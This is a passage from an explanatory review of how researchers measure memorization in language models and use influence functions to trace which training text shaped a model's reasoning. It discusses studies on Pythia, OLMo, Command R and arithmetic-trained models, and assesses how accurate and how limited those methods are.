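Among the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the method detected stronger and longer-lasting memorization in the larger ones. Memorization of many batches was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data, and it was strongest for the last batches. This agrees with the experiments in which models forgot questions planted early in training.

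The method used by Lesci and colleagues gives averages for whole batches, so it cannot show whether a model memorized a particular test question. Its one advantage over mass retraining is that its scores describe one actual model, which is usually what people are arguing about, whereas Zhang's scores describe what a type of model tends to memorize.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure. Suppose that halfway through training, a model has a loss of 0.9 on a text it has seen, while a model trained without that text has a loss of 1.1. Counterfactual memorization is already positive. But if the second model later reaches 0.7 just by learning the language, the first model could have reached 0.9 without memorizing the text. Ghosh and colleagues therefore count a text as memorized only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without it ever reaches.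 To avoid retraining for each text, they estimate that lowest loss from unseen strings that are equally common in the language.

The cheapest method uses only the finished model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data:

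ratio = P(continuation | its own opening) ÷ average P(continuation | random opening)

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that placeholder name is common everywhere, in which case the ratio is low. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier methods would have counted as memorized were common text of this sort. Across 50 Wikipedia passages, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71.

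However, this ratio can be badly misleading for questions about reasoning. "408" is an unlikely continuation of most texts and a very likely one after "17 × 24 =", so the ratio is high even if the model did the multiplication. Retraining without the line "17 × 24 = 408" would avoid mistaking multiplication for memorization, because a model that can multiply would still answer 408.

### Verbatim extraction and the matched comparison

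Researchers more often use completion tests, in which a model must continue a training text word for word. Lesci and colleagues point out that this measures counterfactual memorization only if the model could not have produced the continuation without training on the text. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a matched comparison, the design that Wu and colleagues used on Qwen2.5. Cooper's group scores the training passages and a set of similar but unseen control passages, for example by the probability that the model reproduces each one, and calculates for each training passage

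p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If 1 of 99 controls scores at least as high as a training passage, p is 0.02. The researchers count a passage as memorized when p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

A test of OLMo 2 32B compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data with 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 in 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, the latter being the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 ÷ 7.54) were therefore false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage that the model reproduced had in fact been in its training data.

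The comparison also exposes weak extraction methods. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and it had worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Success with this method is therefore not evidence that the model memorized the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

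Cooper and colleagues disagree with Liu's and Morris's groups about whether extraction is good evidence of memorization. Both groups stress that models can reproduce text they did not train on. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies treated passages as unseen even though the training data contained near-duplicates of them. Searches by Liu's group support this reply, at least for the passages it looked up. When a long passage passes a matched comparison, that is strong evidence that the model has memorized it or a near copy.

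A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because the test limits false positives but not false negatives. Another prompt might bring the passage out. Even passages that pass may never appear in a model's output, so a researcher who reads only the output can miss most of what the model memorized. A matched comparison with a newer book by the same author indicated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At a thousand attempts per second, producing the least probable of the memorized passages would take several times the age of the universe.

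As with score gaps, memorized solutions are harder to detect in a strong model. Such a model can often write the next line of a solution it has never seen, so it will also score high on new problems used as controls, and its score on a memorized solution has to be even higher to stand out.

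## How influence functions estimate the effect of a document, and how accurate they are

Influence functions estimate how one document affected a model, and they don't require retraining it. Researchers have applied them to models with tens of billions of parameters. The more accurate the scores are, the better they serve as evidence about generality.

### From leave-one-out retraining to a formula

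The method starts from leave-one-out retraining. Train a model on n documents, remove document z, train again, and compare the two models' losses on a query q, such as a question with its answer:

leave-one-out effect = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training with z

A positive effect means that z helped the model with the query. Measuring this for every document would take n retrainings.

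Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, replace the removal with a slight change in weight. Give document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

average loss on all n documents + ε × loss on z

Setting ε to −1/n removes the document entirely. For a very small ε, calculus gives the change in the trained parameters without any retraining. At the minimum, the slope of the total loss is zero in every direction. The extra weight tilts the total loss by a small multiple of z's gradient, and the parameters move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves:

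shift in parameters per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the loss on the query. With ε = −1/n, the result is

effect of removing z on the loss for q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence score is everything after the 1/n, and it has three factors.

- The document gradient, ∇L(z), has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss on the document rises as that parameter increases.
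- The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the corpus. The Hessian H records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse allows large shifts in directions where the other documents barely constrain the model and small shifts where they constrain it tightly.
- The query gradient, ∇L(q), gives how fast the loss on the query rises as each parameter increases.

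In a simple example, a model has two parameters and 100 training documents. The document gradient is (4, −3) and the query gradient is (2, 1). The Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = (4 ÷ 4, −3 ÷ 1) = (1, −3)

influence score = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1

Removing the document would shift the parameters by about (0.01, −0.03) and lower the loss on the query by about 0.01, so the document was slightly harmful. Without the Hessian, the score would have been 2 × 4 + 1 × (−3) = 5, and the same document would have looked helpful.

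### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that makes a matrix of about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which is too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

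EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats changes in the network's outputs as proportional to changes in its parameters. Adding a small constant λ, called damping, to the diagonal ensures that the matrix has an inverse. EK-FAC then assumes that parameters in different layers do not interact, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the output, which lets it build the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. Finally, it corrects part of the resulting error by measuring from data how much the gradients vary in each direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these steps reduce the number of entries to store from a trillion to about 3 million.

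Each candidate document still needs its own gradient, and calculating these for the whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse's group therefore searched only part of the corpus, usually at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens. For some queries, they first selected the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They acknowledge that this shortcut misses some of the most interesting cases, where a passage helps with a query but shares few words with it.

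### Larger models draw on more abstractly related text

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to study four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had previously analyzed with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters.

One query was a GSM8K problem about a girl who sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a highly ranked passage came from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the next calculated averages from the number of friends each of four girls has. Another query was part of a binary search program with meaningless variable names. The smallest model's top passage just repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the largest model's top passages was a binary search in a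 different programming language.

The influence of English passages on queries in other languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English passages that mattered for an English query had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations.

Word order was an exception, because a passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A sentence that mentions the first president and then names Washington would help a model complete "The first president was", but one that names him first would help very little. Someone who had learned the fact could use it in either direction, so this result counts against the idea that the model learned it in a general form.

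The influence was spread over many passages. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In eight queries on the largest model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model had learned these answers from many examples together.

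That is evidence against recall of a single stored answer, but not against the blending that Kambhampati describes. A low score also does not rule out memorization. A model that has memorized a passage already predicts it almost perfectly, so the passage's gradient is small and its score may be small too.

The researchers also selected which examples to show. They left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they do not know whether that influence is an error or a real effect. They chose the binary search program, which ranked third after this filtering, because they found it interesting. The contrast between small and large models recurred across many kinds of query, which makes it more convincing than any single pair of passages.

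### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. This assumption holds for simple statistical models such as logistic regression, where influence scores match leave-one-out retraining well. Neural networks have many equally good sets of parameters, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

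Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested influence scores on small networks. They deleted one training example at a time, retrained the network, and compared the change in loss with the scores. For five networks that classify handwritten digits, the rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the scores were almost unrelated to the actual changes in loss.

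They traced most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution whether or not the deleted example mattered. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones, while retraining does not. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the example. Errors in the calculation were much smaller.

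Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To find the effect of removing z, start from the finished model and find the parameters that minimize

change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ ÷ 2) × (distance moved by the parameters)²

This means pushing the finished model to do worse on z while changing everything else as little as possible. For the same five networks, influence scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the result. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts this interpretation and describes the damped formula as exact for this quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, introduces the interpretation because the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

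Bae and colleagues argue that the new quantity is still useful for many of the usual purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, and that some of what retraining measures is a nuisance. Their defense is weaker in the dispute over reasoning, because people there want to know what a model could have learned without certain text, while the new quantity describes small changes to a model that has already learned. Grosse and colleagues, who checked their scores against this quantity rather than retraining, expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connected parts of a network that carry out a computation. If a model acquires a general method by forming such a circuit, researchers may not be able to tell from its influence scores which documents were responsible.

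Chance differences between training runs affect influence scores too. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping the order of two images between the runs. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

Panda and colleagues also point out that an average effect can hide how much the effect varies between training runs. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will usually notice only the first. They therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish training runs that include an example from runs that leave it out.

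### Do high scores find the text the model needed?

Earlier studies of pretraining data had mostly judged influence scores by whether the top documents looked relevant. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on cases where they knew which text the model had needed:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove the sentences that contain it from the corpus.
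2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since these depend on the removed sentences.
4. Score about 5 million sentences from the full corpus for each of those queries, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

Each grammatical query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the researchers ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct one. They tested three methods, including K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction. The table shows results in percent for models trained on about 5 billion tokens. Guessing would get half of the grammatical pairs right and almost none of the facts.

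| Property | Example (correct / incorrect) | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top-10 precision, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Question structure | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
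| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

The scores clearly carry information, since sentences about a particular fact are such a tiny share of the 5 million that even 26% is far above chance. An ordinary keyword search did better than the influence methods on reflexive pronouns, where all of its top ten results contained the property, and matched the best influence method on question structure, but it did worse on the other properties.

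Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

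The model needed the removed sentences, but it may also have needed some of the other 70% of the top sentences, so a precision of 30% doesn't mean that those were all errors. The researchers did not retrain without them, so they can't tell which ones the model needed. They also trained only one model for each condition, and their models were tiny by current standards.

Individual rankings also depended on technical choices. On a small sample of queries, the version of EK-FAC that Grosse's group used produced rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from two other versions. Although the versions put different sentences at the top, about as many of them were the right kind, and the top-10 precision of the version Grosse's group used was never more than 6 points below the best.

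### Following the whole training run

Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) avoids the Hessian by working backward through every step of training to calculate how a tiny change in a document's weight would change the final loss on the query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative the metagradient. The metagradient is exact for a single training run with a fixed starting point and document order, but only for tiny changes in weight. Removing a document is a larger change, so researchers still have to check the predictions by retraining.

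The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers remove various sets of training text, retrain without each set, and compare the effects that the method predicted with those they measured. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of sets and there are no ties. If a method ranks five sets correctly except for swapping two neighbors, the squared differences add up to 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

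In November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues ran this check in *MathaMAGICal* on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and computer code. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 7 and 45, then multiplying by 3 to get 156.

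The larger model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 problems, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. This is direct evidence of novelty and some generality, since the model combined operations in an order it had never seen. But the generality was narrow. The arithmetic models solved at most 2% of problems worded in ordinary English, and their accuracy mostly collapsed when the numbers went beyond the range used in training.

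Influence scores over a full training run were nearly useless. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step the method went back. At 0.45% per step, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 over 100 steps and about 10⁵⁹ over the full 30,518. The second factor is too large for the usual 32-bit number format, and almost half of the scores overflowed. When Lee and colleagues limited the growth, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another. With 12 removals per run, neither is distinguishable from chance.

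For the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over short windows of 100 training steps. These windows covered times before the model could solve any test problems, while it was learning to solve them, and when it could already solve most of them. The method can therefore accurately predict which text matters at a given stage, but not over the whole of training.

Lee and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, which multiplies the document and query gradients without a Hessian. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 on the windows they tested, yet it produced a plausible ranking, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. A plausible list of influential documents is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate, even when the list comes from EK-FAC. Lee and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so the low LDS they found over the full run does not measure its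 accuracy.

### Single documents and kinds of text

The scores for individual 512-token blocks of text were also inconsistent from one run to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the old ones.

Patterns by type of data did carry over. The table shows how common each type was among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the text, when the larger model was starting to solve test problems. Chance would give a value of 1. The last column shows how many of the 200 problems the model solved, averaged over three runs, when the researchers deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from that point on.

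| Type of data | Most helpful 5% | Most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented at both extremes. The scores showed that the model was sensitive to these types, but only deletion showed whether they helped overall. The four arithmetic types came out in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples were the only type in the same format as the test, so deleting them may have removed the expected layout as well as the method. Deleting web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data, which could explain the improvement.

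Differences between types of document can be reliable even when individual scores are not, because averaging many scores reduces random error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that worked solutions help with a question by 1 unit more than news articles do, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units. Comparing one solution with one article would give the right order only 53% of the time, but comparing the averages of 1,000 solutions and 1,000 articles would do so about 99% of the time.

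Averaging does not remove an error that affects every document of a type, such as giving too much weight to short fragments. A claim that models learn arithmetic mainly from worked solutions is credible when the pattern recurs across many questions and several training runs, and much more credible when a model retrained without worked solutions does worse at arithmetic.

A claim about one document needs far more support, whether the document ranks high or low. A web page at the top of the list for one answer may not be there after another training run. The model may also have depended on text that contains the answer even when no such text appears near the top. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, sentences that connected the two halves of a fact filled at most 35% of the top ten places, even for facts that the model failed to learn without them.

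## What influence studies have found about reasoning

Influence scores are more reliable for kinds of text than for single documents. They are still useful for comparing the retrieval view and the procedure view, which differ on the kinds of text a model draws on to answer a mathematical question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested both views on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Their results are mainly evidence about generality.

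### What each view predicts

A model that retrieves the answers to the steps of a problem should depend heavily on a few documents that contain those answers, and on different documents for each question. If it applies a general method instead, it should depend slightly on each of many documents, and these should be largely the same for every question of that type.

Ruis and colleagues also used factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, to see what retrieval looks like in influence scores. Without tools, a model can answer these questions only by recalling something from training. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did 20 two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved 20 linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91, and both calculated the slopes of 20 lines, each defined by two points.

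The researchers chose tasks on which a model answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They had to restrict the numbers to find such tasks, so the sums used numbers up to 20, the equations always had a positive solution, and no answer was a fraction. Each model also got 20 control questions, which looked similar but included the answer in the prompt. In one of them, the model had to give the slope of a line after being told it was −22.

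The documents were 5 million passages of 512 tokens, sampled evenly from the whole of pretraining. Using EK-FAC, the researchers estimated each passage's influence on a model's entire response, including the working. Long responses contain more to influence than short ones, so they divided each score by the response's information content, measured in nats:

influence per nat = influence score ÷ −ln P(response)

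If a model gives its response a probability of e^−20, the response contains 20 nats of information, so a document with an influence score of 0.1 has an influence of 0.005 per nat.

### Answers rank high for facts, methods for slopes

For each question, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. They searched with keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted the answer as found if separate documents contained the steps. For (7 − 4) × 7, for example, one document might contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21.

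| | 7B, factual | 7B, reasoning | 35B, factual | 35B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 7.4% | 30% | 0% |
| Total answers found | 30 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The 7.4% figure is puzzling because two questions out of 40 would be 5%, but the difference from factual questions is large with either number. The larger model's factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, were more obscure, which may be why fewer answers turned up.

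For the slope questions, the top documents often contained the method for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Such documents were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. There were 20 different documents of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Any given document would be in the top 100 by chance for only one question in 50,000, so chance can't explain why these documents appeared repeatedly.

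A document's influence on one reasoning question tended to predict its influence on others of the same type. Across all 5 million documents, the correlation between two such questions was as high as 0.96. Between factual questions, it averaged only 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. Different types of reasoning question showed little correlation, so the results provide no evidence that a document about linear equations helps a model answer questions about slopes.

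The sample did contain answers to steps in at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The researchers found them in documents outside the top 500 when they searched part of the sample. For one question they found the answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

A document that contains an answer may rank highly for another reason. A worksheet on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12, and it includes the step 5 − 3 = 2. But it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably came from the method it shows.

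### Common answers can rank low even if the model recalls them

Some of the contrast between facts and sums may come from how often each appears in the training data. The sum 7 − 4 = 3 must occur many times in a web corpus, so no single copy has much influence, even on a model that has memorized it. Documents containing the answers to small sums would therefore probably rank low even if the model retrieved those answers. The opening date of a particular library appears in far fewer documents, so each of them should have more influence.

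This can't be the full explanation. The height of Mount Everest also appears on many web pages, yet the documents ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th for the question about the tallest mountain state that height. A fairer comparison would pair each sum with a fact that occurs about as often.

The contrast is also weaker for single steps than for complete answers. For the smaller model, the researchers found answers to factual questions in 73 documents, 35 of which ranked in the top 0.02% by influence. They found answers to steps of reasoning questions in 43 documents, 9 of which ranked that high. For the larger model, the figures were 15 of 17 for factual questions and 4 of 7 for reasoning steps. Documents with answers were less likely to be influential for reasoning than for facts, but some were influential for reasoning too.

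Slope questions provide better evidence of novelty, and this evidence doesn't depend on influence scores. More than 4 million pairs of points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100 give a whole-number slope. The models got at least 80% of a sample right, and they can't have stored the answers for most of these pairs. They could still have stored the steps, since there are only about 10,000 possible subtractions using whole numbers from 0 to 100.

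### How much of the correlation is formatting?

Two slope questions had a correlation of 0.89 when the model's responses differed only in the numbers. Another pair had a correlation of only 0.55, although both answers were −22, apparently because the layouts differed. Ruis and colleagues conclude that formatting and procedure both contribute.

To separate them, they took the highest correlation between any question of a given type and any question that required no reasoning, then counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within that type had a higher correlation.

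| Task | Pairs above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 | 73% |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 | 63% |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 | 44% |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 | 18% |

The researchers accept that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. The evidence for a shared procedure is therefore good for slopes, mixed for arithmetic and poor for equations.

They also argue that formatting can't be the only explanation, because two questions with very different responses had a correlation of 0.35. But these were control questions, one about a line's slope and one about bananas on a tree, so they had no procedure in common either. Something other than format or procedure can evidently produce a correlation of that size.

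The control questions also did not require the model to write out a calculation. A document might make the phrase "change in y" more probable in every slope response without helping the model subtract. The researchers noticed that the numbers in a response hardly affected the correlations, and they suggest that the numbers may depend on the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They scored only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated attention as fixed. They may therefore have traced where the models learned the formula and layout of a slope answer, but not where they learned arithmetic.

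In one response, the model correctly found a ratio of −1, then wrote that it would multiply by −1, and still gave the answer as −1. The answer is right, but the last step is nonsense. A document gets a high influence score for making the whole response more probable, including the mistake. A better control would use a different calculation in the same layout, such as adding the two differences instead of dividing them.

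### An unexpected result about concentration

On average, documents had less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on more general documents when they reason. However, documents also had higher and more variable influence on the control questions than on the reasoning questions, even though the control prompts contained the answers. High influence per nat is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is recalling something from training.

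Another result went against the procedure view's prediction. For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Among the 500 most influential documents for questions it answered correctly, influence fell with rank roughly as

influence ∝ rank^−0.36 for reasoning questions

influence ∝ rank^−0.32 for factual questions

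The most influential document had about 9 times the influence of the 500th for reasoning, and about 7 times for facts. The difference is small, and the researchers say it may be noise. For the slope question with the steepest decline in influence, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati.

They also suggest that a fact has to appear many times in the training data for a model to memorize it, so the model's factual answers may draw on more documents than its reasoning does. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it reverses the original prediction. If the procedure view is compatible with both concentrated and dispersed influence, neither is evidence for it.

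### The limits of the sample and the models

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of what the models trained on, so it may have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that many answers were in the sample but ranked low, and that the correlations mostly disappear for control questions. They add that a model is unlikely to need rare documents to subtract small numbers. This last point is convincing, but it also makes it more likely that the model saw the answers so often that no single copy had much influence.

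The study also leaves out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the responses. The researchers cite earlier work that found fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. This reasonably supports the claim that the models learned what a slope is during pretraining. It is less convincing for the step-by-step layout of the answers, which fine-tuning often teaches and which accounts for part of the correlations.

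The two Command R models were trained on the same data, but their influence scores had an average correlation of only 0.02 on the 36 questions they shared. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one. The difference may have little to do with size, since Lee and colleagues found that rankings barely matched between runs of a model of the same size. Even so, documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked high for slope questions in both Command R models.

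Ruis and colleagues present their results as "evidence, and not proof". They say that models can, in principle, reason by combining methods from many documents, but accept that models sometimes retrieve answers instead. Their results make it unlikely that the models relied on a few documents containing the answers when calculating slopes, but leave open whether they did so for small sums.

### Does removing influential text do any harm?

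Ruis's group tested influence scores by removing fine-tuning data. When they removed 2,000 of 8,000 reading comprehension examples at random and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest, it scored 57%. When they instead removed the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores, it scored 38%. The scores therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The group did not retrain a Command R model without the slope documents, which would have been extremely expensive.

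In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for grammar, using all of their models' training data. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and estimated each sentence's influence on how the models handled 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contained it directly. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained and retrained the models.

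In one of the tests, the model has to prefer "themselves" to "itself" after a plural subject that contains a relative clause. An influential sentence for that test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no relative clause but matches the pronoun to its subject.

Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the sentences were not just generally useful text. Compared with random sentences, they shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences but much more of the relevant grammatical structure.

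For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those examples did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. This does not show that direct examples were unimportant, because many remained in the corpus.

This is good causal evidence that models learn a pattern from sentences that are related to it but do not contain it, as we would expect if the procedure view is right. It is less clear how robust the learned patterns were, because the largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed. Choosing between two sentences takes no chain of steps, so the results may not extend to mathematics.

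In arithmetic, the closest comparison is the deletion experiment by Lee and colleagues. Removing descriptions of calculations in words from the training data did little harm to their small models' performance, but removing worked examples in the format of the test did much more. If the models had learned a method independently of how it was presented, deleting the descriptions should have done more harm. "Procedural knowledge" in these models seems to mean demonstrations of a particular kind rather than any text that explains what to do.

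### Does code help with mathematics?

Many developers believe that training on code improves a model's reasoning, and the Command R results seem to support this. For the smaller model, text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was 50 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the larger model, it was 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common as expected.

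But code and StackExchange were just as overrepresented among the most harmful documents, and they were also overrepresented for control questions that required no reasoning. The models were sensitive to this text, but the scores do not show that it helped overall.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that code can help by preparing a model to learn. They pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the other solved 26. Deleting code from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than deleting random text, so influence scores for that phase alone would not have shown the benefit of the earlier code.

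Even text with no meaning can prepare a model in this way. In *Procedural Pretraining*, training models on sequences of balanced brackets raised their accuracy at finding an item in a long context from 10% to 98%. Brackets contain no answers to retrieve, so this is strong evidence that a skill can carry over from unrelated text. However, finding an item is a much simpler skill than solving equations.

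### Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data, which Ruis's group had left out. They began with a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on short mathematical solutions and programming exercises. Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics questions and code examples on code questions, but each also helped with the other. Harder mathematics problems helped more than easy ones, even on GSM8K's grade-school questions.

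This transfer between subjects is compatible with the lack of transfer between slopes and equations in Command R. Kou and colleagues averaged scores over whole categories of examples, while Ruis and colleagues checked whether the same documents mattered for both tasks.

Kou's group then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 17,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, hard mathematics and programming problems had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming problems had the most influence on code. To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, and trained again. They also tried the opposite replacements. The table gives accuracy in percent.

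| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder math and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier math and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder math and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
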